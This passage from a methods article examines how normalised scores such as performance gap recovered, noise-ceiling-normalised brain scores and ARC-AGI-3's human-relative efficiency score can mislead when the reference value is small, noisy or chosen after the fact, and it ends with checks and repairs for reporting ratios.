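| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | SEAM | 0.08 | +3.36 | 4,200% |

The PKU-SafeRLHF test has 1,222 pairs, so a gap of 0.08 points amounts to a single pair. The standard deviation between runs was 0.48 points for the supervisor's accuracy and 0.42 for the ceiling's, so the gap could easily have been negative. The published accuracies are also rounded to two decimal places, so the gap could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.09 points, and the PGR of 4,200% could be anywhere from about 3,700% to 4,800%.

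Averaging makes such values harder to notice. The naive method's mean PGR over the twelve combinations of model and dataset is 141%, which suggests that the students outperformed their ceilings. Most of that comes from the one result with a gap of 0.08, and without it the mean is 61%. Dividing the summed gains by the summed gaps gives 54%.

### Reporting percentage points instead

Le and colleagues include PGR only so that their results can be compared with earlier work, and they warn that it can take very large negative values when the gap is small or the student is far below its supervisor. Yet they cite a PGR of 1,537.5% as an example of high performance on familiar data, where the student had gained only 1.23 points.

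Their main measures are differences in percentage points. One is the student's gain over its supervisor, measured on the dataset used for training and on unfamiliar datasets. Another is how far the student falls below a ceiling model trained on correct labels from the dataset used for testing. On familiar data, this gap averaged 1.01 points for the naive method, 8.73 for SEAM and −0.11 for ANCHOR. The negative value means that ANCHOR's students scored slightly above their ceilings on average.

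Another advantage of differences is that researchers can split them into parts that add up to the total. On unfamiliar data, naive students were 6.37 points below the ceiling on average. A large model trained on correct labels from the original dataset was 5.22 points below it, which leaves 1.15 points attributable to the weak labels. For ANCHOR, the total was 5.45 points, of which weak labels accounted for 0.23. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset, and better supervision on the original data would not have removed it.

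Percentage points do not show how much improvement was possible. A 3-point gain closes most of a 4-point gap but little of a 40-point one. Small differences can also still look important when reported in percentage points. Shi and colleagues raised a Qwen model's accuracy on science questions from 87.3% to 87.9%, which increased PGR by 9.6 points because the gap was 6.2 points. The standard test for that dataset has 1,000 questions, according to *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). If Shi and colleagues used all of them, both figures describe a gain of 6 correct answers.

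Yang and colleagues mainly report plain accuracy, and plot the floor and ceiling beside it where they have both. In one experiment, they used 6,020 difficult questions from OlympicArena, a collection of olympiad-style problems, without solutions or final answers for training. The final student scored 15.65% on 313 test questions, compared with 11.82% for its supervisor, a gain of 12 questions, or about 1.4 standard errors if the errors are independent. Training a ceiling requires correct answers, so they had no ceiling for this experiment and PGR cannot be calculated. Burns and colleagues point out that the same would be true of tasks on which AI systems outperform people and nobody can check the answers.

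## When the ceiling is estimated from noisy data

Researchers who compare language models with the human brain also divide by a measured ceiling, but they cannot train a model to find it. They estimate from noisy brain recordings how well a perfect model could predict those recordings, then divide each real model's score by that estimate. If the estimate is too low, every model looks closer to the brain than it is.

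### How a brain score is computed

The recordings often come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Researchers divide the brain into voxels, cubes two or three millimetres wide, and get a new reading for each voxel every second or two. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, follow the standard procedure:

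1. Volunteers listen to a story in the scanner, and the researchers give a language model the same text.
2. For each word, the researchers extract a list of numbers from the model, such as the activations of one layer. They add up the lists for all words spoken within the same 1.5-second reading.
3. Blood oxygen responds several seconds late, so they combine the numbers for the current reading with those for the previous five.
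4. For each voxel in each person, they fit a linear regression that predicts the readings from these numbers, using four fifths of the story.
5. They predict the remaining fifth and calculate the correlation between predicted and measured readings. Each fifth serves once as the test, and the average of the five correlations is the brain score.

The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect model of how the brain responds to the story would reach. It is below 1 because the readings also contain scanner noise and brain activity unrelated to the story.

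### A standard ceiling formula

Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, played one test story to each volunteer ten times and averaged the responses. They estimated the ceiling for each voxel as

ceiling = 1 / √(1 + (1/*n*) × *NP*/*SP*)

Here *n* is the number of repeats, *SP* (signal power) is the variance of the response that the story causes, and *NP* (noise power) is the variance of everything else in a single scan. The formula gives the correlation between the noise-free response and the measured average.

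Suppose the noise power in a single scan is nine times the signal power. The ceiling is then 0.32 for one scan and 0.73 for an average of ten. A model that has a correlation of 0.20 with the single scan would have a correlation of about 0.46 with the average, but its normalised score would be 63% in both cases. Without normalisation, the model would seem more than twice as good on the averaged data.

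Averaging over repeats reduces the noise, and the disagreement between repeats gives an estimate of how much noise there is. When each person hears a story only once, researchers instead check how well other participants' responses predict that person's.

When normalising a model's correlation with noisy data, it is easy to divide by the reliability of the data instead of its square root. Reliability is commonly measured as the correlation between the averages of two halves of the repeats, corrected for the number of repeats. It limits the share of variance a model can explain, so its square root limits the correlation. If the reliability is 0.25, a correlation of 0.20 is 40% of the true limit of 0.50, but a researcher who divides by 0.25 will report 80%. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 that found this mistake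 to be common.

### Small ceilings and large percentages

Published ceilings can be very low. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) compared fMRI recordings of people listening to audiobooks with wav2vec 2.0, a model that processes raw sound. They estimated the ceiling from 290 participants by predicting each person's responses from the average of everyone else's.

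| Brain area | Brain score | Noise ceiling | Normalised score | Normalised score of an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex | 0.025 | 0.117 | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Heschl's gyrus (early hearing) | 0.214 | 0.287 | 74.4% | 66.9% |
| Superior temporal gyrus (speech) | 0.089 | 0.181 | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| Inferior frontal gyrus (language) | 0.034 | 0.149 | 22.8% | 15.9% |
| Motor areas | 0.013 | 0.094 | 13.8% | 11.9% |

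A correlation of 0.025 accounts for about 0.06% of the variation in the readings, but becomes 18.8% when divided by the ceiling. In Heschl's gyrus, a correlation of 0.214 accounts for less than 5% of the variation and becomes 74.4%. The normalised scores are legitimate if the ceilings are right, since most of the variation may be noise that no model could predict, but they depend almost entirely on the ceilings. They are also weak evidence of what the model has learned, because a network with random weights reached 66.9% in Heschl's gyrus.

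Millet and colleagues divided the model's score by the ceiling in each voxel and then averaged the ratios, which gave 18.8%. Dividing the whole-cortex averages instead gives 0.025/0.117, or 21%. The second figure is higher because the model tended to reach a larger share of the ceiling in voxels with high ceilings.

### A pattern that changed after the division

Ceilings differ between brain areas, so dividing by them can change which areas seem to match a model best. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used brain recordings from 17 people who saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in sentences, word clouds and labelled pictures. They measured how consistently each area responded to the same concept across the three formats. To test whether 15 models predicted the more consistent areas better, they correlated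 each area's consistency with how well the models predicted it, across 360 areas.

| Format | Correlation before dividing by the ceiling | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Word clouds | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Pictures | 0.17 | 0.02 |

An area with a clean signal tends to have both consistent responses and good predictions, which produces a correlation between the two even if the models have nothing to do with concepts. Dividing by the ceiling is meant to remove this effect. For sentences, consistency accounted for 62% of the variation between areas before the division and 21% after it. The division also left the relation stronger for word clouds than for sentences, and the already weak relation for pictures disappeared.

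Ryskina and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold because the correlations remain positive, which is fair for the two text formats. The true strength of the relation is uncertain, though, because the corrected figures may be too low. Errors in the estimated ceilings add noise to the ratios, which weakens any correlation. Consistent areas also probably have higher ceilings, so the division lowers their scores most.

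### Scores above 1 and the 0.35 cut-off

Antonello and colleagues found that the model's correlation exceeded the estimated ceiling in some voxels, so the normalised score was above 1. They attribute this to random noise, which distorts the ratio most where the ceiling is low.

Antonello and colleagues raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25, and their brain maps show only voxels with a ceiling above 0.35. Raising low ceilings limits extreme ratios but makes noisy voxels look badly modelled. A voxel with a score of 0.08 and a ceiling of 0.10 gets a normalised score of 32% instead of 80%. They used normalised scores only in their analysis of the ceiling and reported raw correlations everywhere else. Their map of the room for improvement shows the ceiling minus the brain score, which does not become extreme when the ceiling is small.

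The 0.35 cut-off helps keep readers from mistaking noise for a well-modelled area. But a blank patch on the map may be an area that doesn't respond to language, or one that responds too weakly to detect with ten repeats. Voxels whose ceilings were overestimated by chance are also more likely to pass the cut-off, which makes normalised scores near the threshold slightly too low.

A threshold of 0.35 also means different things in different studies, because the ceiling depends on the number of repeats. By the formula above, a voxel with a ceiling of 0.35 for ten repeats has a ceiling of 0.117 for a single scan. That is also the average ceiling in Millet and colleagues' data, where each recording was of a single listening. Applying the 0.35 threshold to their area averages would remove every area in the table, even Heschl's gyrus at 0.287.

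### Why estimated ceilings are often too low

A cut-off guards against random errors but not against bias in the estimation method. Maier and colleagues derived what the common methods measure and found that most of them underestimate the ceiling in at least some settings.

They describe each recording, or trial, as a weighted sum of signals that the stimulus produces, plus noise. Trials can present the stimulus to the same person again or to someone else. In the homogeneous case, the weights are the same in every trial, which is roughly true when one person sees the same images repeatedly. In the heterogeneous case, the weights differ between trials, as they do between people whose brains are organised differently.

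The table covers five methods. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for the first four and gave a geometric argument for the last. The first two methods estimate the ceiling for an average over trials, and the other three estimate it for a single trial.

| Method | What researchers calculate | Homogeneous trials | Heterogeneous trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across-trial variance | Signal variance, after subtracting noise estimated from the disagreement between trials | Accurate for long recordings | Too low, but less so with more trials |
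| Split-half reliability | Correlation between the averages of two halves, corrected for the number of trials | Accurate for long recordings if all trials are equally noisy | Too low, but less so with more trials |
| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlation between one trial and the average of the others | Too low, but less so with more trials | Too low however many trials there are |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | The same, but with the trial included in the average | Usually too high, but less so with more trials | Too low once there are enough trials |
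| Leave-one-out prediction | Correlation between one trial and a regression's prediction of it from the others | At or below the true ceiling | Too low in practice |

The first method goes wrong because it counts real differences between people as noise. Let *W* be the variance of the averaged signal, *V* the variance of the weights between trials (summed over the signals), σ² the noise variance of one trial and *n* the number of trials. For long recordings,

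true ceiling² = *W* / (*W* + σ²/*n*)

estimated ceiling² = (*W* − *V*/(*n* − 1)) / (*W* + σ²/*n*)

With *W* = 1, *V* = 1, σ² = 4 and four participants, the true ceiling is 0.71 and the estimate is 0.58. A brain score of 0.50 then normalises to 87% of the ceiling instead of 71%. With 16 participants, the true ceiling is 0.89 and the estimate is 0.86, so the error in the ceiling falls from 0.13 to 0.03.

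Adding participants does not solve the problem for the two single-trial correlations. Researchers fit the regression from model to brain separately for each person, so a model can predict that person's own mixture of signals, but the group average contains a different mixture. As the group grows, both correlations approach the true ceiling multiplied by the cosine similarity between the person's mixture weights and the average weights. If that similarity is 0.8, both will estimate a true ceiling of 0.30 as 0.24, even with thousands of participants.

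Leave-one-out prediction can in principle avoid this by learning how to recombine other people's signals, but it needs a lot of data. One of the data sets has 16 participants and 296 voxels in the primary visual cortex, so predicting one person from the others would mean fitting 4,440 predictors to only 1,976 time points. A regression fitted to so little data predicts new readings poorly, which lowers the estimate.

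Maier and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated recordings from a grid of 100 voxels, where they knew the true ceiling. To imitate different people, they shifted the position of each signal on the grid from trial to trial. The simulations matched the formulas closely, except that the first two methods overestimated the ceiling when the signal was weak and there were few trials, because they set negative estimates to zero. Noise shared between trials would make all five estimates too high.

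They then compared the simulations with three real data sets: fMRI from one person who saw 100 images 12 times, EEG from one person who saw 200 images 80 times, and fMRI from 16 people who watched an episode of *Sherlock*. The estimates changed with the number of trials much as they had in the simulations. This supports the theory but does not show how large the errors are in real data, because different true ceilings can produce the same curves. None of the data sets tested language on its own.

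Rahimi and colleagues included each person in the group average and called the resulting ceiling conservative because it is higher than one that leaves the person out. The simulation results cast doubt on this precaution. When the simulated people differed from one another, this type of ceiling fell below the true one with about eight or more participants, and the three data sets Rahimi and colleagues used had between 18 and 86 before exclusions.

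A ceiling that is 20% too low makes every score normalised by it 25% too high. Models tested on the same voxel keep their order because they share the denominator, but comparisons between brain areas are less reliable. Suppose a model scores 0.25 in two areas that both have a true ceiling of 0.50. If responses vary more between people in the second area, the estimated ceilings might be 0.45 and 0.30, and the model would seem to reach 56% of the ceiling in the first area and 83% in the second.

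When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval from the raw brain score to the normalised score, with the upper end capped at 1. Millet and colleagues use a variant of leave-one-out prediction, which gives only a lower bound, so their result for Heschl's gyrus would become roughly 0.21 to 0.74. The interval is wide because the true ceiling could be anywhere between the estimate and 1.

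Whether a ceiling is too low also depends on the research question. Maier and colleagues count everything reproducible in one person as signal. A researcher who wants to know whether a model captures what brains have in common should exclude individual peculiarities, which lowers the true ceiling. Maier and colleagues argue that the estimates would still be too low, because people also mix the common signals differently.

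### The claim that models had reached the ceiling

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in *The neural architecture of language* that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in brain responses to sentences. If so, better models could explain almost nothing more in those recordings.

That study introduced leave-one-out prediction. Its authors estimated the ceiling for groups of different sizes and extended the trend to an infinite number of people with the curve

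ceiling(*n*) = *c* × (1 − e^(−*n*/τ))

where *c* is the final ceiling and τ sets how quickly the curve levels off. Maier and colleagues, whose work Schrimpf co-supervised, now conclude that this curve gives ceilings that are too low. It assumes that the estimate levels off quickly, and it ignores the growing number of predictors. They suggest that this may explain why published brain scores often exceed ceilings estimated this way. They did not recalculate the 2021 ceilings, so the size of the error in the original result is unknown.

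Other results also suggest room for improvement. Antonello and colleagues found that scores rose by about 15% between models of 125 million and 30 billion parameters. Even the larger model was well below the ceiling in the angular gyrus, an area associated with the meaning of language, though it was close to the ceiling in parts of the auditory cortex and the precuneus. This shows that "nearly all" is not true of language areas in general, but it does not directly contradict the 2021 result, because the two studies used different recordings and different ceilings.

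A separate objection is that the numerator can be inflated. In *Nature Communications* (2026), Hadidi and colleagues argue that models and brains can seem to match because of weak methods and overlooked confounds, which are other properties of the stimulus or recording that a model happens to track. Antonello and colleagues found such a confound in their own data. Readings in some voxels drift during the first minute or so of a scan, and a model given a long context can track how recently the story began. This inflated scores by up to 20% until they excluded the first 100 seconds.

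Rahimi and colleagues calculated how much each layer of a model contributes to predicting the next word and used these contributions to predict brain activity. In the last layer, the contributions reflected little more than how many words the person had just heard, yet they were the best predictor for many voxels in every language area examined. The noise ceiling does not correct for this, because the brain's response to word rate is reproducible and therefore counts as signal. A model could therefore score well against even a perfectly estimated ceiling by tracking word rate instead of meaning.

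## When the reference is a chosen human baseline

A human baseline also comes from a small group of people, but the evaluator has to choose a reference, such as the fastest player, the typical player among those who finished, or the average of everyone who tried. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, changed their reference in April 2026, weeks after launch, and published scores from before and after the change.

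### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Each game has at least six levels, and the player must complete each level to reach the next. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps the rest private, including 55 "semi-private" games on which it tests commercial models.

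The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares an AI's number of actions, *a*, with the number *h* that a human needed when playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls are free. The current calculation has five steps:

1. For each completed level, divide *h* by *a* and square the result. As with speed-ups, the reference count goes on top because a lower count is better.
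2. Cap the level score at 1.15, and give unfinished levels 0.
3. Average the level scores within the game, with a weight of 1 for level 1, 2 for level 2 and so on.
4. Cap the game score at the completed levels' share of the total weight.
5. Average the scores of all the games.

An invented six-level game shows how this works.

| Level (and weight) | Human actions *h* | AI actions *a* | (*h*/*a*)² | Level score |
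|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 50 | Not finished | | 0 |

The weighted sum is 7.74 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 36.9%. The cap in step 4 is 15/21, or 71.4%, and has no effect here. It would lower the score if the AI had earned 1.15 on each of the first five levels, because the average would then be 82.1%.

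The revised version of the paper is inconsistent about the level cap. Its equation caps *h*/*a* at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of 1.3225, but its text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's official *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* supports the text, since it limits a level's score to 1.15. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used the official scorer, also gives a formula that squares first and then caps.

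The order of capping and squaring matters because credit above 1 on one level can make up for a shortfall on another. Suppose an AI earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game. With the cap after squaring, it can take up to 26% more actions than the human on the last level and still get 100% for the game. With the cap before squaring, it can take up to 127% more.

### What one extra action costs

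Actions are counted in whole numbers, so the score is coarse when *h* is small. An AI that takes one more action than the human loses 1 − (*h*/(*h* + 1))² of the level's score.

| Human actions *h* | Level score with one extra action | Level score with one action fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 115% (capped) |
| 10 | 83% | 115% (capped) |
| 20 | 91% | 111% |
| 50 | 96% | 104% |

One extra action therefore lowers a level's score by 36% when *h* is 4 and by about 4% when *h* is 50. Both kinds of level can occur in the same game, as in the public game vc33, where level 1 takes a person fewer than 5 actions and level 6 takes about 50.

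The level weights offset much of this difference, because short levels tend to come first. The game vc33 has seven levels, so level 1 has 1/28 of the weight and level 6 has 6/28. If *h* is 4 on level 1, one extra action there lowers the game score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 points on level 6. With equal weights, the reductions would be 5.1 and 0.6 points.

Errors in the human count also affect the score. Because the ratio is squared, the relative error in an uncapped level score is about twice that in the human count. In the median public game, five people finished the last level. If the counts of such players typically vary by 40%, the median of five has a standard error of about 21%, so the level score has an error of about 43%. Averaging over many levels reduces this noise, but it remains large when an AI completes only a few.

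### Squaring and the action limit

Squaring turns half of human efficiency into a score of 25% and a tenth into 1%. It also makes the score more sensitive to improvements at higher efficiency. Going from 80% to 90% of human efficiency adds 17 percentage points to a level score, while going from 20% to 30% adds only 5.

Squaring the efficiency ratio cannot change which AI ranks higher on a single level, but it can change the ranking when scores are averaged across levels. Suppose two levels count equally. AI A has 50% of human efficiency on both, and AI B has 80% on one and 10% on the other. A has the higher average ratio, 50% to 45%, but B has the higher average squared ratio, 32.5% to 25%.

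An action limit also affects very low scores. Testing a model can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. A model that finished the level after that point would score at most (1/5)², or 4%, on it, and the limit's effect on scores is negligible according to the revised paper.

That is true of the level itself, but stopping there also prevents the AI from reaching later levels. Suppose an AI needs six times as many actions as the human baseline to understand the first level of a six-level game and then matches the human on the other five. It would score 95% without the limit and 0 with it. The problem is worse when *h* is small, since a baseline of 4 allows only 20 actions to explore.

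There is some evidence that the limits affect scores. When Han and colleagues relaxed the action limit and extended the time limit from 12 to 48 hours, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 47.3% to 51.7%. They changed both limits together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from relaxing the action limit.

### From the second-best human to the median

At launch, *h* was the second-lowest action count on each level among roughly ten members of the public. The designers skipped the best player to exclude outliers. In April they replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the level cap from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason for each change.

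The first reason was luck. On at least one level, an early choice could make the minimum number of actions unreachable, however well the player did afterwards. Suppose ten people choose between two doors, five picking each. The first door leads to a solution in 6 actions and the second in 10. The second-best count is 6, so an AI that picks the second door scores 36%. The median under the new rule is 10, so the same AI scores 100%.

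The second reason was that, with a cap of 100%, one weak level kept a player's overall score below 100% even if they easily beat the baseline on every other level. The higher cap lets strong levels compensate for weak ones. ARC Prize still describes a score of 100% as beating every level at least as efficiently as the median human, but the example with 26% more actions shows that this no longer follows from the formula.

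The new rule takes the median only among people who completed the level, and uses the higher of the two middle counts when an even number of people completed it. If four or five people complete a level, third place sets the baseline. If two or three do, second place sets it, as before. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so the change made no difference on the last level of those games. Each of those levels has between 20% and 29% of the weight in its game.

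The old rule was also stricter on some levels than on others. All ten players finished the game r11l, so its second-best player was near the top of the whole group. Only two of 14 finished bp35, so the second-best player on its last level was the slower of the two who finished.

### Why the launch scores changed order

The revised paper also changed the scores of the four models tested at launch.

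| Model | March version | April revision | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% | +0.03 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% | −0.06 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% | +0.25 |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% | +0.10 |

Opus 4.6 moved from third place to first. The new baseline is the obvious explanation, but it doesn't explain one of the four score changes, GPT 5.4's fall from 0.26% to 0.2%. The median count is never lower than the second-best count, and the cap went up, so rescoring the same runs couldn't lower a score. The fall may not be real, though. The revised figures seem to have been shortened to one decimal place, and while rounding would turn 0.26% into 0.3%, dropping the second decimal would give 0.2%.

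Grok's rise is also hard to explain by rescoring. If Grok had completed no levels, it would score zero with any baseline. If its original 0.00% was a tiny score rounded down, the new rules would have had to multiply it at least tenfold. Rescoring could more plausibly explain the doubling for Opus 4.6, since the median count would only need to be about 1.4 times the second-best count on the levels the model completed. The higher cap could have added at most 15%.

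ARC Prize did not mention rerunning the models in its announcement, its changelog or the revised paper. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 public games on 14 April, the day of the scoring change, but no updates to the semi-private games, which the scores in the table come from. New runs or unlisted changes to the semi-private games could explain the new order, so we can't tell how much of it is due to the baseline.

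The differences are tiny in any case. Matching the human on the first level of a six-level game earns 1/21 of that game's score, which adds 0.087 points to an average over 55 games. Opus 4.6 leads Gemini by little more than that. The designers made first levels easy and accept that random play will sometimes solve them. ARC Prize put the net effect of the scoring changes at +0.5 points for humans and AI, but the four models gained only 0.08 points on average.

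### The critics' case

The launch claim was that humans solve 100% of the games while AI scores below 1%, and critics objected to the comparison. *momom2's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens it to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the AI figure also depends on efficiency. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also warned at launch that the two figures were not on the same scale.

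The objection is correct, and the published data show how far the average tester falls below 100%. People finished the game in 145 of 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. Those who gave up don't affect the baseline for the levels they didn't complete, but an AI that stops at the same point scores zero on those levels. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48%. momom2's rougher estimate, based on the paper's graphs, is 40% to 80%.

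ARC Prize says that the testers were ordinary members of the public and that its central claim is only that people can solve every game without training. But it did exclude sessions in which people rushed through games with little effort. Even with a fairer comparison, the gap at launch was real, since 48% is still about 100 times the best AI score. The choice of human baseline matters much more for scores between 48% and 100%, which can be below the baseline but above the average tester.

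If each level has a separate baseline, the combined reference also may not match any real person. Suppose two players need 10 and 12 actions on the first level and 40 each on the second, while two others need 40 each on the first and 10 and 12 on the second. The second-best count is 12 on both levels, for a total of 24, although nobody finished both in fewer than 50. The median is less demanding, but it can still combine different people's results.

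The designers compare levels separately because long levels would otherwise dominate. On vc33, being 10% less efficient on level 6 adds 5 actions, as many as a person needs for all of level 1. The designers also want to show where an AI struggles and to stop it from wasting actions on one level because it saved them on another. Han and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol took 1,135 actions in a game called ls20, where the human baselines sum to 776. Squaring the ratio of these totals would give 47%, but the official score was 75%.

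momom2 argues that squaring penalises below-human performance for no good reason and, together with the cap, leaves little more than a test of whether an AI matches the human. The designers reply that a plain ratio would give half credit for taking twice as many actions, which makes it harder to distinguish near-human play from clearly worse play. Squaring is a reasonable choice for AI systems close to the human level. It was less useful at launch, when every model scored near zero, because it compresses differences in that range.

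Recent results suggest that completing levels now matters more than the exact penalty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) tested an agent called SARBLOH that completed 143 of the 183 public levels. It earned the maximum score of 115% on 62% of those, and its median action count was 0.77 times the human's. Its overall score was still 59.4%, mostly because of the levels it did not finish, and replacing the squared ratio with a plain one would not change its score on those levels.

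### Latest scores and the test harness

Models have improved a lot since ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 after the change of baseline. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in one setup and 99.9% in another, with the same human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

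The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings too. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, respectively.

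| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and condensed history | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | VISTA | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Official | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | VISTA | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |

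VISTA, the harness that Han and colleagues built, shows the model images instead of grids of numbers and lets it look back at any earlier frame. Opus 5 also used a higher reasoning setting with VISTA than in the official test, so the harness may not account for its whole gain. The games are public, and Han and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen them in training. This makes the scores weaker evidence of how the models would do on new games.

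ARC Prize originally rejected specialised harnesses because their benefits did not carry over reliably. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. But The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, said testers could use general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for the test, if they reported the settings and the cost clearly. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less fair.

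The claim in that headline also compares scores from two different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the harder semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with the official harness, slightly above OpenAI's score.

With the best harnesses, the cap hides most of the remaining differences. Opus 5 with VISTA scored 100% in the games bp35 and m0r0, though it used 80% as many actions as the human baseline in the first and 20% as many in the second. Across all 25 games, GPT-5.6 Sol used 25% more actions than Opus 5 but scored one point lower. For Astra, ARC Prize therefore also reports raw action counts. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

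Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is harder to compare with people. It is well below the 100% baseline but above OpenAI's 48% estimate for the average tester. That estimate is for the public games, while Astra played the private ones, which ARC Prize says are considerably harder for people too. The average tester would probably score below 48% on those.

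## How to choose, test and report a denominator

ARC Prize changed its human baseline after publishing scores. Evaluators can find most problems with a denominator before publication with five checks. The first two need no data, so they belong at the design stage.

### Five checks, in order

1. **Decide what 0 and 1 should mean.** Work out the scores of a system that guesses, a system that does nothing and the reference itself. If a guessing model scores 0.42, as it can when accuracies are divided without a floor, the formula needs a floor. This check comes first because a precise estimate of the wrong quantity is useless.
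2. **Ask whether the reference can be zero or negative.** A running time cannot be, but a gain over a baseline, a logit difference or a human score minus a random score can. If the true value is close to zero, more data will confirm that without making the ratio usable, so the evaluator needs another reference or one of the repairs below.
3. **Divide the reference by its standard error.** The result shows how far it lies from zero compared with its noise, and so whether the ratio can be trusted.
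4. **Check whether the reference varies along the axis or between the systems.** If it does, differences in the ratio may come from the reference. Suppose one modified model keeps 90% of its base model's 60% accuracy and another keeps 80% of its base model's 75%. The first has the higher ratio, but its accuracy is 54% and the other's is 60%.
5. **Repeat the analysis with another defensible reference.** If the order of the systems changes, the result depends on the reference as well as on the systems. The evaluator should pick the alternative before seeing the results, and it has to pass the other checks too.

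The table gives rough guidance for the third check.

| Distance of the reference from zero | Upward bias of the average ratio | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 standard errors | Below 1% | Divide, and use the ordinary error formula |
| 4 to 10 | About 1% to 6% | Divide, and include the reference's error in the interval |
| 2 to 4 | Above 6% and hard to predict | Use Fieller's method and report the raw values |
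| Below 2 | No useful estimate | Do not divide |

These boundaries are rules of thumb, although the last is close to the 1.96 standard errors at which Fieller's 95% set becomes unbounded. The standard error has to include every relevant source of variation. Suppose a reference gain of 6 points comes from one training run and has a standard error of 0.7 points from the choice of questions. Using that error alone, the gain is 8.6 standard errors from zero. If the gain also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined error is √(0.7² + 2²) = 2.1 points, and the gain is only 2.8 standard errors from zero.

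### Repairs that keep the raw values

The simplest fix is to report the difference *N* − *D* in raw units. If the errors are independent, its standard error is √(SE(*N*)² + SE(*D*)²), which does not grow as *D* approaches zero. However, differences in seconds and differences in points have no common scale, so they cannot be averaged. A difference also doesn't show how much improvement was possible.

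Plotting *N* and *D* separately keeps the most information. In a scatter plot of *N* against *D*, the ratio for each task is the slope of the line from the origin to that task's point. Near the origin, a small error in either quantity changes the slope a lot, so unreliable ratios are easy to spot. The plot takes more space than a single score and doesn't produce a ranking.

Wu and colleagues used plots of this kind to trace extreme unfaithfulness scores to weak behaviours. They expect other normalised scores to vary in the same way in any system where a few specialised parts respond strongly to an input and the rest hardly react.

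Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators, Σ*N*/Σ*D*, moves the denominator further from zero relative to its standard error. For example, six references of 2, each with an independent standard error of 0.5, are each 4 standard errors from zero. Their total is 12 with a standard error of 1.2, so it is almost 10 standard errors from zero. However, the tasks need a common unit, tasks with large references dominate the result, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

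### Minimum denominators and added constants

An evaluator can also set a minimum denominator, *d*, and either exclude every task whose reference, *D*, is below it or replace *D* with max(*D*, *d*). Excluding tasks limits the conclusion to those that remain, while replacing *D* keeps every task but lowers the ratios of those below the minimum. The evaluator has to fix the rule in advance, because otherwise they could try several minimums and pick the one that gives the result they prefer.

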